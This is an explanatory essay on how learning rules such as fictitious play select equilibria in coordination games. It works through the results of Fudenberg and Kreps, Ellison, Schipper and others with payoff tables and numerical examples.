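# How learning selects equilibria in coordination games: the results of Fudenberg, Kreps and Ellison

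## What is a coordination game, and why does equilibrium theory not say how it will be played?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which what a person gets depends on other people's choices as well as her own. In a coordination game, one of the simplest of these situations, people do well when their choices fit together, and there is more than one way to do this. Driving on the left works if everyone does it, and so does driving on the right. Colleagues who exchange documents gain by using the same text editor, almost regardless of which one they use. Both examples come from *Coordination Games and Local Interactions* (Weidenholzer, 2010), a survey of the field.

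People who can talk to each other can often agree quickly on how to coordinate. It is harder when they can't talk and each has to work out what to expect from what others have done before. The economists Drew Fudenberg and David Kreps asked whether players who learn in this way end up in an equilibrium. Glenn Ellison asked how long a population takes to settle on one way of playing, and how much that time depends on who meets whom. Their work starts from a gap in older game theory, which deals with players who reason rather than learn. Game theorists can list the stable ways of playing a coordination game, but they have not been able to work out from reasoning alone which one to expect.

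### One game, three equilibria

In the technical sense a game consists of players, a set of choices for each of them, and a payoff to each player for every combination of choices. Take two players who choose at the same moment between A and B, with these payoffs (the row player's comes first):

| | Other plays A | Other plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Plays A** | 3, 3 | 2, 0 |
| **Plays B** | 0, 2 | 4, 4 |

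Two players who both choose A earn 3 each, and two who both choose B earn 4 each. When an A-player meets a B-player, the A-player gets 2 and the B-player gets nothing. In Weidenholzer's notation, a and b are the payoffs from matching on A and on B, while c and d are what the A-player and the B-player get in a mismatch. Here a = 3, b = 4, c = 2 and d = 0. A player's best response is the choice that earns the most given what the other player does. Because a is larger than d and b is larger than c, each choice is the best response to itself.

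A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which everyone is playing a best response, so nobody gains by changing alone. It is strict if anyone who changed alone would do worse. Both playing A is a strict equilibrium, since a player who alone switched to B would fall from 3 to 0. Both playing B is also one, since a player who alone switched to A would fall from 4 to 2.

A third equilibrium appears once players may randomise. Suppose a player thinks the other will choose A with probability q. Playing A then earns qa + (1−q)c on average, and playing B earns qd + (1−q)b. The two are equal when q(a−d) = (1−q)(b−c), which gives the threshold

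q* = (b−c)/(a−d+b−c).

With the numbers above, playing A earns 2 + q on average and playing B earns 4 − 4q, and these are equal at q* = 2/5. A player does better with A if she thinks the other will choose A with probability above 2/5, does better with B if she thinks the probability is lower, and is indifferent at exactly 2/5. So if both players choose A with probability 2/5, neither can gain by doing anything else, and the pair of randomised choices is a mixed equilibrium. The players then mismatch 48 per cent of the time and earn 2.4 each on average, less than in either strict equilibrium.

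### Why refinements leave both strict equilibria standing

Some Nash equilibria are not believable. In games with several moves, for instance, an equilibrium may depend on a threat that nobody would carry out when the time came. From the 1960s on, game theorists therefore proposed stricter tests, called refinements, that an equilibrium must pass to count as a reasonable prediction. Many refinements require the equilibrium to survive a small chance that an opponent makes a mistake, or a small change in the payoffs.

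The mixed equilibrium of the running game looks vulnerable to this kind of test, because a player whose estimate of q moves from 0.40 to 0.41 is no longer indifferent and should play A for certain. Van Damme (2002), in the handbook chapter *Strategic equilibrium*, points out that several of the best-known refinements still allow equilibria of this sort, but at least one, which Ehud Kalai and Dov Samet called persistence, rules them out.

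No such test can rule out a strict equilibrium, because a player who deviates alone loses a definite amount, and a small enough doubt cannot make up for that loss. In the running game, the doubt would have to be large. Someone who expects A should stick to A unless the chance of meeting B exceeds 3/5, and someone who expects B should stick to B unless the chance of meeting A exceeds 2/5. Van Damme concludes that a strict equilibrium passes every test proposed by the time he wrote. Evolutionary stability, a test from biology, requires that a population playing one way can resist a small group of newcomers who play another. It does not select between the two strict equilibria either. Sandholm (2007), in *Evolutionary Game Theory*, applies it to a close relative of the running game and finds that it removes the mixed equilibrium and keeps both strict ones.

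This is awkward for the theory because one of the main arguments for Nash equilibrium relies on there being a single answer. The argument, which goes back to John Nash, is roughly that if there were a correct theory of how rational people play, and the players knew it, its prediction would have to be an equilibrium, since otherwise some player would want to depart from it. Mailath (1998), in *Do People Play Nash Equilibrium?*, objects that this presupposes a theory with a unique prediction for each game, "and that is precisely what is at issue". Mailath's example is a team of workers who each choose high or low effort. Bruce works hard because he believes everyone else will work hard, while Sheila takes it easy because she believes everyone else will take it easy. Each has a good reason for choosing an action that belongs to an equilibrium, but their choices together are not an equilibrium.

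### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten tried to construct rules that would pick exactly one equilibrium in every game, based on the game's mathematical structure alone. Two of their criteria matter for coordination games, and they conflict in the running example.

An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it pays everyone more than the other equilibrium does. Here that is B, which pays each player 4, compared with 3 for A. A choice is risk-dominant if it is the best response to an opponent who is equally likely to make either choice. Here that is A, which earns 2.5 on average against such an opponent, compared with 2 for B. In a symmetric game with two choices, A is risk-dominant exactly when q* is below one half, or equivalently, when a player loses more by deviating alone from the A equilibrium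 (3 here) than from the B equilibrium (2 here).

Payoff dominance is appealing because both players prefer B, both know it, and they have no conflict of interest that would lead either to expect anything else. In *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, van Damme and Carlsson (1993) give a version of this argument that they trace to Thomas Schelling. The players know that if they could talk they would agree on B, so they can choose B without talking. Van Damme and Carlsson object that this comes close to assuming that the players reason as a group, when the thing to be explained is why two separate people, each unsure of the other, would take the risk. To test intuition, they offer a bet in which you win $10,000 if a stranger accepts the same bet and lose $90,000 if the stranger declines. Both accepting is a strict equilibrium and is better for both of you than both declining, but accepting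 makes sense only if you are more than 90 per cent sure that the stranger will accept.

Risk dominance starts from that uncertainty. Harsanyi and Selten imagined players who know that the solution is either A or B, but not yet which. Each player assigns some probability to the other playing A, and an onlooker who doesn't know this probability treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. In the running game, a player chooses A whenever her probability is above 2/5, so the onlooker expects A with probability 3/5. Against an opponent who plays A with probability 3/5, A earns 2.6 and B earns 1.6. Once the players reason like the onlooker, they choose A.

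The weak point is the assumption that all beliefs are equally likely, which van Damme and Carlsson call somewhat ad hoc. In their alternative, which avoids this assumption, the players do not know the payoffs exactly, and each sees them with a small independent error. For some possible payoffs, one choice is best whatever the opponent does, and a player who sees such payoffs will make that choice. A player who sees payoffs just outside that region has to allow for an opponent who sees payoffs inside it, which gives her a reason to make the same choice. The same reasoning then extends step by step to payoffs further away. As van Damme reports the result, in games of two players with two choices, each player makes the risk-dominant choice for the payoffs she has seen, even when both are nearly certain that the other equilibrium would give them both higher payoffs. This argument is much better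 than the onlooker's, but it requires the players to follow a long chain of reasoning about each other's reasoning.

Harsanyi and Selten ranked payoff dominance first, but conceded in a postscript that their reasons were not compelling. By 1995 Harsanyi had changed his mind and proposed leaving payoff comparisons out.

Risk dominance depends only on best responses, as one of Harsanyi and Selten's axioms for it requires, whereas payoff dominance also depends on payoff differences that a player's own choice cannot affect. Suppose we subtract 2 from a player's payoff whenever the opponent plays B, whatever the player does. Two B-players now get 2 each, two A-players still get 3 each, and mismatched players get 0. A player cannot avoid the deduction by switching, so best responses are unchanged and the threshold is still 2/5. But A is now payoff-dominant as well as risk-dominant. This difference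 between the criteria matters a good deal once players learn, because a player who merely responds to others has no reason to consider the deduction.

### What silence rules out

Playing without communication means that the players cannot make proposals or promises and that no mediator tells them what to do. In some games, letting them talk would change little. Robert Aumann argued that talk is worthless when a player wants her opponent to make a particular choice regardless of what she plans to do herself. In van Damme's example, the players get 4 each if both take the risk and 2 each if both play safe. If only one plays safe, she gets 3 and the other gets 0. A player who intends to play safe therefore gets 3 rather than 2 if she persuades the other to take the risk, so her urging doesn't show what she intends to do.

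In the running game, by contrast, someone who intends to play A has no motive for proposing B, because an A-player gets 3 from meeting another A-player and only 2 from meeting a B-player. Anyone who proposes B therefore probably means it. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, tested Aumann's argument with experimental subjects. Non-binding talk moved play towards the better-paying equilibrium, but how well it worked depended on the payoffs, and agreements were fragile in the games where Aumann's argument applies. The ban on talking therefore matters in the running game, since two people allowed one sentence each would quite likely both play B.

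Players who don't talk to each other can still learn from past play. They can see what their own opponents did and perhaps what the rest of the population is doing, and in some models they can also see what other people earned. Mailath reviews the usual justifications for equilibrium and considers learning from this sort of experience the least problematic. Past play can also partly substitute for an agreement, because it makes one way of playing obvious to everyone who has seen it, much as drivers know to stop at red without having discussed it.

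### Rules of thumb, and where they lead

Models of learning replace the perfectly rational player with someone who follows a simple rule. Under a best-response rule, she chooses the move that would give her the highest payoff against the play she has observed, and ignores any effect her choice may have on what others do later. The rule is called fictitious play if she predicts the opponent's next move from how often the opponent has made each move in all past rounds.

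A player needs less information to imitate than to play a best response. She copies whichever choice has earned the most among the people she observes, and need not know the game's payoffs or why that choice succeeded. The two rules can lead to different choices. A player who is surrounded by A-players but sees two B-players earning 4 from each other will switch to B if she imitates, but stay with A if she plays a best response to her own opponents.

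Most of these models also allow for mistakes. In each period a player departs from her rule with a small probability ε, the mistake rate. Weidenholzer notes that these departures may represent, among other things, slips, deliberate experiments or the arrival of newcomers who do not know how people have been playing.

Suppose for now that players make no mistakes, and that each of ten players is equally likely to meet any of the other nine. In every period each player has some chance of reconsidering, and those who do play a best response to what the other nine are currently doing. A is the best response if more than two fifths of the others play it. Two fifths of nine is 3.6, so a player who reconsiders chooses A if at least four others play it and B otherwise. The state of the population is the number of A-players, from 0 to 10. If it is five or more, everyone who reconsiders chooses A,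 and the number rises to 10. If it is three or fewer, everyone who reconsiders chooses B, and the number falls to 0. If it is four, the outcome depends on who reconsiders first, because each A-player sees only three other A-players and would switch to B, while each B-player sees four and would switch to A.

A process like this is a Markov chain, which means that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state and not on how the population reached it. The states 0 and 10 are absorbing, meaning that the chain never leaves them once it enters. Each is also a convention, a state in which everyone makes the same choice. So simple learning brings the ten players to a strict equilibrium without any of the reasoning that Harsanyi and Selten required, but which equilibrium they reach depends on where they started. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation and Long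 Run Equilibria in Games*, singled out the risk-dominant equilibrium by adding rare mistakes to such a process.

### Two players or a crowd

It matters a great deal whether the same two people keep meeting or members of a large population meet in changing pairs. In a population, the threshold q* is a share of the players. If more than two fifths of a player's possible opponents play A, she should play A too. The mixed equilibrium becomes a population in which two fifths of the members always play A and the rest always play B, so no individual has to randomize. A player can also reasonably ignore her effect on future play, since one player among thousands can hardly change what the others do and may never meet the same partner again.

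That justification fails when the same two people keep meeting. Mailath warns that population models are poorly suited to small numbers, because people who know they are few will notice that others respond to them. Suppose the pair has settled on A and one of them starts to play B in order to teach the other. She gets 0 instead of 3 in every round until the other follows, and 4 instead of 3 in every round after that. If the teaching takes ten rounds, she loses 30, and she gains overall if more than thirty rounds remain after that. A player who follows the best-response rule will never try to teach in this way.

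## What can two players learn by watching each other's past moves?

Suppose two people play the running game repeatedly. They cannot talk, but they see what the other did after each round and can use it to predict the other's next move. In 1838 Antoine Augustin Cournot modelled rivals who each expect the other to repeat their last move. In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, players base their predictions on the whole record of past moves instead. It began as a method for computing equilibria, or perhaps as a description of how a player reasons before a game, hence the name. Economists later adopted it as a model of learning.

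### Counting and responding

A player in this model starts with a weight on each move the opponent might make, reflecting what she expects before the first round. After each round, she adds 1 to the weight on the move she just saw. Her belief that the opponent will play A next is the weight on A divided by the sum of the weights, and she plays a best response to that belief. In the running game, she plays A if her belief is above the threshold of 2/5 and B if it is below.

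The table shows two pairs of players over three rounds. In one pair, both players start with weight 1 on A and 1 on B, and in the other, both start with 1 on A and 2 on B. The two players in a pair have the same weights throughout, so one line describes both players.

| Start | Round | Weights (A, B) | Belief in A | A would earn | B would earn | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1, 1 | 1/2 | 2.50 | 2.00 | A |
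| | 2 | 2, 1 | 2/3 | 2.67 | 1.33 | A |
| | 3 | 3, 1 | 3/4 | 2.75 | 1.00 | A |
| (1, 2) | 1 | 1, 2 | 1/3 | 2.33 | 2.67 | B |
| | 2 | 1, 3 | 1/4 | 2.25 | 3.00 | B |
| | 3 | 1, 4 | 1/5 | 2.20 | 3.20 | B |

One pair plays A forever and the other plays B forever, and the only difference between them is one unit of initial weight. Players who start with different expectations may mismatch for a while before they settle on the same action. If one starts at (2, 1) and the other at (1, 2), the first plays A and the second plays B in the first round. Both then have weights (2, 2) and play A in every later round. If they start at (1, 1) and (1, 4), they also mismatch once, but settle on B.

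Larger starting weights make a player slower to learn. Someone who starts at (1, 2) and meets an opponent who always plays A will switch to A after one round. Someone who starts at (100, 200) has the same initial belief but needs 34 rounds. Experience has the same effect, so a pair that has played B for a long time is much harder to shift than a pair that has just begun.

Once two fictitious players have played a strict equilibrium, they play it in every later round, as both runs in the table illustrate. This is Proposition 3.0 in Fudenberg and Kreps's 1992 working paper, *Learning Mixed Equilibria*. When they first play the equilibrium, each player's move is a best response to her belief about her opponent. Seeing him make his equilibrium move shifts her belief part of the way towards certainty that he will make it. Her own move was at least as good as any other under the old belief and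 would be strictly better under certainty, so it is strictly better under the new belief, which is a weighted average of the two. She therefore repeats it, and by the same reasoning so does he.

Fudenberg and Kreps point out that a Bayesian would also form her beliefs by counting if she thought that her opponent drew every move from the same unknown probabilities, and if her prior over those probabilities was a Dirichlet distribution, which is mathematically convenient. For two moves, the reference article *Belief Learning* works out a case that corresponds to weights of (1, 1), in which the player treats every probability of A between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Harsanyi and Selten gave their imaginary onlooker the same belief. Two players with these weights therefore begin with A, the risk-dominant choice, and by Proposition 3.0 never leave it. The only evidence they see for A over B is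 that they are already playing it.

The assumption of fixed probabilities is false while both players are learning, because each player's moves respond to the other's. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Learning and Equilibrium*, call the assumption a reasonable first hypothesis in many situations, but they don't expect people to keep it when it obviously fails. In the running example, it becomes more accurate once a pair has settled, because each player then makes the same move every time.

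### Looser rules

Fudenberg and Kreps found fictitious play rigid and ad hoc, and asked how much of it they could drop. They split a model of learning into an assessment rule and a behaviour rule. The assessment rule gives a player's prediction for the coming round after any possible history. The behaviour rule gives her choice, which may be random.

Their weakest condition on predictions, which they took from Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, is that assessments are adaptive. A player's assessments are adaptive if, for any date and any small probability, there is a later time after which she gives no more than that probability to moves her opponent has not made since that date. Fictitious play meets this condition, as do Cournot's rule of expecting the last move again and the rather strange rule of treating every move that makes up at least 1 per cent of past play as equally likely.

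An adaptive player can still be badly wrong about frequencies. If her opponent plays A in one round out of four, counting brings her belief in A towards 1/4 and she plays B, whereas the 1 per cent rule gives her a belief of 1/2 and she plays A. Fudenberg and Kreps therefore define a stronger condition. Assessments are asymptotically empirical if the gap between a player's prediction and the observed frequencies shrinks to zero as the rounds accumulate, whatever the history. Fictitious play meets this condition because its starting weights matter less and less. Every asymptotically empirical rule is adaptive, but the 1 per cent rule is adaptive without being asymptotically empirical. Fudenberg and Kreps concede that the stronger condition does not suit everyone, since a player who suspects that her opponent changes habits from time to time has good reason to give recent rounds more weight.

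A player is myopic if she maximises her expected payoff in the current round, given her assessment. Fudenberg and Kreps relax this in two ways. A player is asymptotically myopic if the expected payoff she gives up, averaged over her random choices, stays below a bound that shrinks to zero over time. She is strongly asymptotically myopic if the expected payoff given up by each move she might make stays below such a bound. Suppose a player is certain that her opponent will play A, but plays B in round t with probability 1/t. She gives up 3 when she plays B, so her average loss is 3/t, which shrinks to zero, and she is asymptotically myopic. She isn't strongly asymptotically myopic, because the loss from playing B remains 3 in every round.

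### What these rules exclude

By Proposition 4.1, if players with adaptive assessments and strongly asymptotically myopic behaviour can end up each repeating one move for ever, those moves form a Nash equilibrium. In the running game, therefore, one player cannot go on choosing A for ever while the other goes on choosing B. The B-player would earn nothing. Because her assessments are adaptive, she would become nearly certain that the other will play A, and would then expect B to earn her almost 3 less than A. Strong asymptotic myopia allows only losses that shrink to zero, so she must eventually stop playing B. The same reasoning works in any finite game, with any number of players.

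Fudenberg and Kreps use the prisoners' dilemma to show why the word "strongly" is necessary. In that game each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose each player cooperates in round t with probability 1/t and defects otherwise. This behaviour is asymptotically myopic, because the probability of cooperating, the worse move, shrinks towards zero. Yet a history in which both cooperate in every round is compatible with these rules, in the sense that any finite stretch of it has a positive probability (about 1 in 13 trillion for the first ten rounds). The rules therefore allow a history in which the players for ever repeat a pair of moves that is not an equilibrium.

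The example is a little artificial, since the probability that both players cooperate forever is zero. With probability one, each player cooperates infinitely often, but they both cooperate in the same round only finitely many times. Strong asymptotic myopia removes the problem by ruling out the bad move once the bound is small enough. The other remedy is to state the theorem in terms of probabilities, as Fudenberg and Kreps do later in the paper.

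Play may keep changing even as the share of rounds in which each player makes each move approaches a limit. Proposition 4.2 shows that, with two players, these limiting shares form a Nash equilibrium, possibly a mixed one, if the players' assessments are asymptotically empirical and their behaviour is strongly asymptotically myopic. This is because each player's prediction approaches the opponent's limiting shares. Any move that is not a best response to those shares eventually looks worse by at least some fixed amount, and the player drops it. Its share then falls to zero, so only best responses can have a positive share in the limit.

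Adaptive assessments are too weak for this result. Fudenberg and Kreps give an example from matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to choose heads half the time. In the example, the players treat heads and tails as equally likely as long as each has come up in at least a tenth of past rounds. This leaves both players indifferent, and both choose heads in every third round and tails in the others. Neither ever notices the pattern, so the shares settle at one third heads and two thirds tails, which is not an equilibrium.

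By Proposition 4.2, the share of A in the running game can converge only to 0, 2/5 or 1, but the proposition does not guarantee that it converges. Koichi Miyasawa proved in 1961 that shares converge under fictitious play in two-by-two games, provided ties are handled carefully, but in 1964 Lloyd Shapley found a larger game in which they don't. Shares can also converge while the players miscoordinate in every round, as happens in a battle-of-the-sexes example. For this reason Fudenberg and Kreps turned from observed shares to intended behaviour, meaning the probabilities with which a player chooses her moves.

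Players who randomise can have runs of luck, so the result for intended behaviour has to allow for chance. Fudenberg and Kreps call a combination of strategies unstable if it has some small neighbourhood in which intended play has zero probability of staying for ever, whatever has happened before. By Proposition 6.1, every combination that is not a Nash equilibrium is unstable if assessments are asymptotically empirical and behaviour is asymptotically myopic. The result needs only the weaker form of myopia and holds for any number of players.

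The running game illustrates the proof. Suppose both players always play A with probability between 0.45 and 0.55. By the law of large numbers, the observed share of A will almost surely end up in that range, and so will each player's prediction. But even at a prediction of 0.45, A earns 2.45 on average and B only 2.20. A player who keeps choosing B nearly half the time therefore loses at least a tenth of a unit per round on average, and the loss does not shrink. Asymptotic myopia rules that out, so she must move towards playing A almost always, which takes her out of the range.

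### Every equilibrium survives

The same conditions do not rule out any Nash equilibria. Fudenberg and Kreps call a combination of strategies locally stable if there are some asymptotically empirical assessments and some asymptotically myopic behaviour rules under which intended play converges to it with a probability as close to one as we like, given a suitable history. Proposition 6.4 states that every Nash equilibrium is locally stable.

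This is easy for the two strict equilibria of the running game, since fictitious play with the right starting weights leads to either, but harder for the mixed equilibrium. Suppose each player chooses A with probability 2/5 as long as this is nearly a best response to what she has observed, and otherwise switches to an ordinary best response. If she has observed a share q of A-moves, A earns 5q − 2 more than B, so an error of 0.05 in the share makes one choice better by 0.25. Chance typically produces an error of about 0.05 after 100 rounds and about 0.005 after 10,000. If the payoff loss each player tolerates shrinks slowly enough compared with these fluctuations, there is at least an even chance that neither player ever switches. By a standard theorem of probability, there are then histories after which this chance is as close to one as desired.

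In a second construction, the players always play exact best responses, but their beliefs need not exactly match past play. Each believes that the other is playing exactly the equilibrium mixture, and abandons that belief only if the evidence against it becomes strong.

Fudenberg and Kreps found neither construction very plausible. The players use exactly the right probabilities "for no positive reason at all", since an indifferent player could play differently and do just as well. They saw a better case for mixed equilibria when small private shocks disturb each player's payoffs. They also conceded that their assumptions were too weak, because they allow every equilibrium, including some that look unreasonable.

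Proposition 6.1 covers every rule that meets the conditions, whereas Proposition 6.4 promises only that for each equilibrium there is some rule that works. A particular rule may well exclude an equilibrium. Under exact fictitious play, for instance, a player randomises only when she is exactly indifferent, so intended play will not normally converge to the mixed equilibrium. The same rule can still reach either A or B, however, so the theorems don't predict which strict equilibrium will occur, although they give good reason to expect that two people who have settled down are in an equilibrium. Predicting which one requires an addition, such as knowledge of the players' starting expectations or, as in Kandori, Mailath and Rob's work, rare mistakes.

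### Steering an opponent who learns

All of these results assume that players care, at least in the long run, only about the round in front of them. Fudenberg and Kreps themselves called this a "fairly unsavory combination" with the assumption that the same players keep meeting. They illustrate the trouble with the following game, in which player 1 picks a row and player 2 a column:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
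|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Row 2** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Row 2 pays player 1 more than row 1 whatever player 2 does. If she is myopic, she will end up playing it, player 2 will learn to answer with column 1, and she will earn 2 a round. Suppose instead she plays row 1 every time and player 2 uses fictitious play. He prefers column 2 once his belief in row 1 is above one third. If he starts with weights of 1 on row 1 and 5 on row 2, he will switch after two rounds. She earns 1 in each of those rounds and 3 in every round after that, so by the fifth round her total is higher than if she had earned 2 a round. Economists call the payoff of 3 the Stackelberg leader's payoff, which is what a player can get by committing to a move and letting the other respond. She could do even better by playing row 2 occasionally, as long as she keeps his belief in row 1 above one third.

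In the running game, where teaching helps both players, the teacher loses more payoff the more rounds of A the learner has already seen. Suppose one player in the pair that starts with weights (1, 1) plays B in the first round. Her opponent's weights become (1, 2), and he plays B in the second. If she keeps playing B, she recovers her loss after three more rounds. If she waited until after ten rounds of A, she would have to play B sixteen times before he followed, losing 48 in total, and after a hundred rounds she would have to play it 151 times.

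Schipper (2021), in *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games*, turned this kind of example into a general objection to learning rules, such as fictitious play, that use a player's own payoffs and the opponent's past moves but not the opponent's payoffs. The objection uses two games in which Rowena chooses b or c and Colin chooses a or b. Colin's payoffs are the same in both games. In the first, c is always better for Rowena, and play should settle where she chooses c and Colin chooses a. In the second, b is always better for her, and play should settle where both choose b and get 13 each. But if she behaves in the second game as she would in the first, Colin cannot tell the games apart, so he learns to play a. She then gets 15 and he gets 7.

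From this Schipper concludes that no rule of this kind can both lead to a Nash equilibrium in every finite game and be worth adopting against someone else who uses it. Averaged over all two-player games with an equilibrium in unrandomised choices, a player who knows the payoffs and teaches such a learner gets at least the Stackelberg leader's payoff, which is strictly more than she would get by learning too. Schipper finds an exception in common-interest games, where one outcome is strictly better for both players than every other. The running game is one of these, and its best outcome is for both to play B. If players know they will face only common-interest games, there is a rule that leads them to the best outcome, and neither has a reason to teach. Fictitious play is not such a rule, because it can leave a pair stuck at A.

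Fudenberg and Levine had already rejected the standard that Schipper applies. They argue that one cannot explain how people come to play an equilibrium by assuming that their learning rules are already in equilibrium with each other. They ask only that a learning rule have no fairly obvious and simple alternative that does better. This weaker standard seems sensible, but myopia fails it when the same two people keep meeting. The rule "play B until the other person catches on" is very simple, and in the running game it beats fictitious play for anyone with a little patience and an early start.

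### A crowd of strangers

Fudenberg and Kreps considered two defences of myopia for a fixed pair and were not happy with either. The first is that players care little about the future. But people need to play often in order to learn, and if the rounds come quickly, only an extraordinarily impatient player would ignore the next few. The second is that each player thinks her opponent's behaviour is fixed, or soon will be, so she cannot influence it. But then she must think her opponent is very unlike herself, since her own behaviour is still changing. Even if she only expects him to settle down eventually, she is assuming that he will do so faster than she does.

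They preferred to combine the defences by imagining a large population, with, say, five thousand people in each player's role. They told three stories about how such people might meet:

- In each period chance picks one group to play, and everybody sees what its members do. Any one person plays so rarely that the immediate payoff outweighs anything that might happen the next time.
- Everybody plays in each period with randomly chosen partners, and afterwards learns what share of the population made each move. One person can hardly affect the reported share.
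- Everybody plays in each period with randomly chosen partners, but remembers only her own encounters and knows nothing of her current partner's past. She is unlikely to meet the same partner again soon, or to meet someone whom that partner has influenced.

These stories make myopia much easier to believe, and Fudenberg and Levine still relied on random anonymous matching when they reviewed the field in 2009. They added the condition that the population must be large relative to the players' patience. But the stories also change what the model describes, because the theorems above concern a small group who meet in every round, not strangers. Fudenberg and Kreps acknowledged the remaining gap, saying it was worth exploring whether the intuition had a firm formal basis.

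Ellison (1997), in *Learning from Personal Experience*, examined the third story. A large population follows a version of fictitious play in which people learn only from their own encounters, and a single rational player joins them. If the intuition were completely right, this player could do no better than behave myopically like everyone else. Ellison found that the rational player sometimes has an incentive to act otherwise, because changing what one partner does also changes what that partner's later partners see, and they may pass the change on.

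A large population gives only limited protection against one player determined to change how the others play. If a single meeting were always enough to change someone's behaviour, the number of converts could double every round, and that player could reach ten thousand people in about fourteen rounds. Making the population ten times larger would add only three or four rounds. Players who learn by fictitious play resist more than this, because each meeting with someone who hasn't switched adds to the evidence for what they are already doing.

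How much they resist depends on the direction of the change. Ellison found that in two-by-two games the dynamics are asymmetric and favour the risk-dominant equilibrium. The threshold in the running game may explain why. Leaving starting weights aside, someone who has met ten B-players will switch to A after meeting seven A-players, because A then makes up more than two fifths of her experience. Someone who has met ten A-players will not switch to B until she has met sixteen B-players. A rational player who wants to change how the population plays would much rather move it from A to B, since everyone gets 4 at B and only 3 at A, but each convert in that direction takes more than twice as many meetings.

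## Can players' beliefs settle while they go on failing to coordinate?

A player who uses fictitious play counts how often her opponent has made each move and ignores the order of the moves. She can therefore learn how often he makes each move without ever correctly predicting when he will make it. Fudenberg and Kreps constructed an example in which this happens to both players, and revised their definition of learning an equilibrium as a result.

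The example uses the battle of the sexes, a coordination game in which the players prefer different equilibria. Two people would rather spend the evening together than apart, but they prefer different places. Each can insist on her own preference or give way to the other's. They meet only if one insists and the other gives way.

| | Player 2 insists | Player 2 gives way |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 insists** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
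| **Player 1 gives way** | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

A player who thinks the other will insist with probability p expects to earn 2(1−p) by insisting and p by giving way, so she should insist if p is below 2/3. In the mixed equilibrium, both insist with probability 2/3, and each earns an average of 2/3 a round.

Suppose both players start with weight 1 on the other insisting and weight √2 on the other giving way. They have the same weights and payoffs, so they make the same choice in every round and never coordinate, because coordinating in this game requires different choices.

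| Round | Weights (insists, gives way) | Belief that the other insists | Insisting would earn | Giving way would earn | Both players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1.41 | 0.41 | 1.17 | 0.41 | insist |
| 2 | 2, 1.41 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.59 | insist |
| 3 | 3, 1.41 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.68 | give way |
| 4 | 3, 2.41 | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.55 | insist |
| 5 | 4, 2.41 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.62 | insist |
| 6 | 5, 2.41 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.67 | give way |

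Both players insist for two rounds, give way for one, and repeat this forever. After 300 rounds, each believes that the other will insist with probability 0.665, and this belief keeps approaching 2/3. Judging by how often they choose each action, they have learned the mixed equilibrium. Each expects to earn about 2/3 in the next round, but neither has earned anything so far. Either player could have averaged 2/3, whatever the other did, by ignoring past play and insisting at random with probability 1/3 in each round.

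The irrational weight √2 guarantees that neither player is ever exactly indifferent. If they were, they might break the tie differently and so meet by accident.

### A coincidence in the payoffs

Fudenberg and Kreps conceded that the example is non-generic among two-by-two games, meaning that almost any small change in the payoffs would destroy it. Sela and Herreiner (1997), in *Fictitious Play in Coordination Games*, show that it depends on the two players' shares of A in the mixed equilibrium adding up to exactly 1. If two fictitious players mismatched for ever in the running game, one would play A exactly when the other played B, so their shares of A would add up to 1. But by Miyasawa's theorem their beliefs must approach an equilibrium. It can't be a strict one, because players who were nearly certain of it would play it. Both shares would therefore have to approach 2/5, their value in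 the mixed equilibrium, and add up to 4/5 instead of 1. So the players must match at some point, and fictitious players who have matched once keep matching.

Players can mismatch for ever only if their two shares in the mixed equilibrium add up to exactly 1. In the running game, this requires a threshold of exactly one half. In the battle of the sexes, player 1 goes to her favourite place with probability 2/3 and player 2 goes there with probability 1/3, so the shares add up to 1.

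If we raise player 1's best payoff from 2 to 2.1 and change nothing else, the pattern breaks in round 6. Player 1 then expects 0.68 from insisting and 0.67 from giving way, so she insists while player 2 gives way, and they meet in every round from then on. With a payoff of 2.01 they first meet in round 51, and with 2.001 in round 516. A slight difference between the players' payoffs can therefore end their failure to coordinate, but it may take hundreds of rounds to do so.

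The coincidence is also unnecessary if players have short memories. Sela and Herreiner study players who count only a fixed number of recent rounds and find that they can fail to coordinate forever over whole ranges of payoffs. This can happen in the running game when both players remember three rounds. Each plays A if the other played A in at least two of them. If they have mismatched three times in a row, one has played A at least twice and the other at most once, so exactly one of them sees enough A-moves to play A, and they mismatch again. The same happens for any threshold share of A-moves between 1/3 and 2/3.

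### From frequencies to behaviour

Fudenberg and Kreps thought that people would notice such patterns, and pointed out that a third player would not know how to interpret them. Suppose her best choice depends on whether the probability that the first two fail to coordinate is at least 2/3. If she multiplies their separate frequencies, she gets 4/9 for both insisting and 1/9 for both giving way, a total of 5/9. If she looks at the pairs of moves, she sees that they have failed to coordinate every time. She can hardly ignore this, so it is odd to assume that the two players themselves do.

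Fudenberg and Kreps suspected that larger games have examples that depend less on the exact payoffs. In rock-paper-scissors, fictitious play leads each player to use each move a third of the time, but from most starting weights, the players hardly ever make the same move in the same round in the long run. Fudenberg and Kreps conjectured that this would still happen if the payoffs changed slightly, but could not prove it.

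Their most basic objection, which doesn't depend on coincidence, is that nobody ends up playing a mixed strategy under fictitious play. Each player makes one move with certainty for a while and then switches to another, usually in longer and longer runs. Echenique (2000), in *Mixed Equilibria in Games of Strategic Complementarities*, gives an even simpler example from matching pennies. If each player expects the other to repeat his last move, they go through the four combinations of heads and tails in a fixed order. Each shows heads half the time, as in equilibrium, but a player who noticed the order could win every round.

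This is why Fudenberg and Kreps required players' intended behaviour to converge, and not just the frequencies of their actions. For intended behaviour to converge to a mixed equilibrium, players need a reason to randomise in the right proportions, and players who are indifferent between their actions have no such reason.

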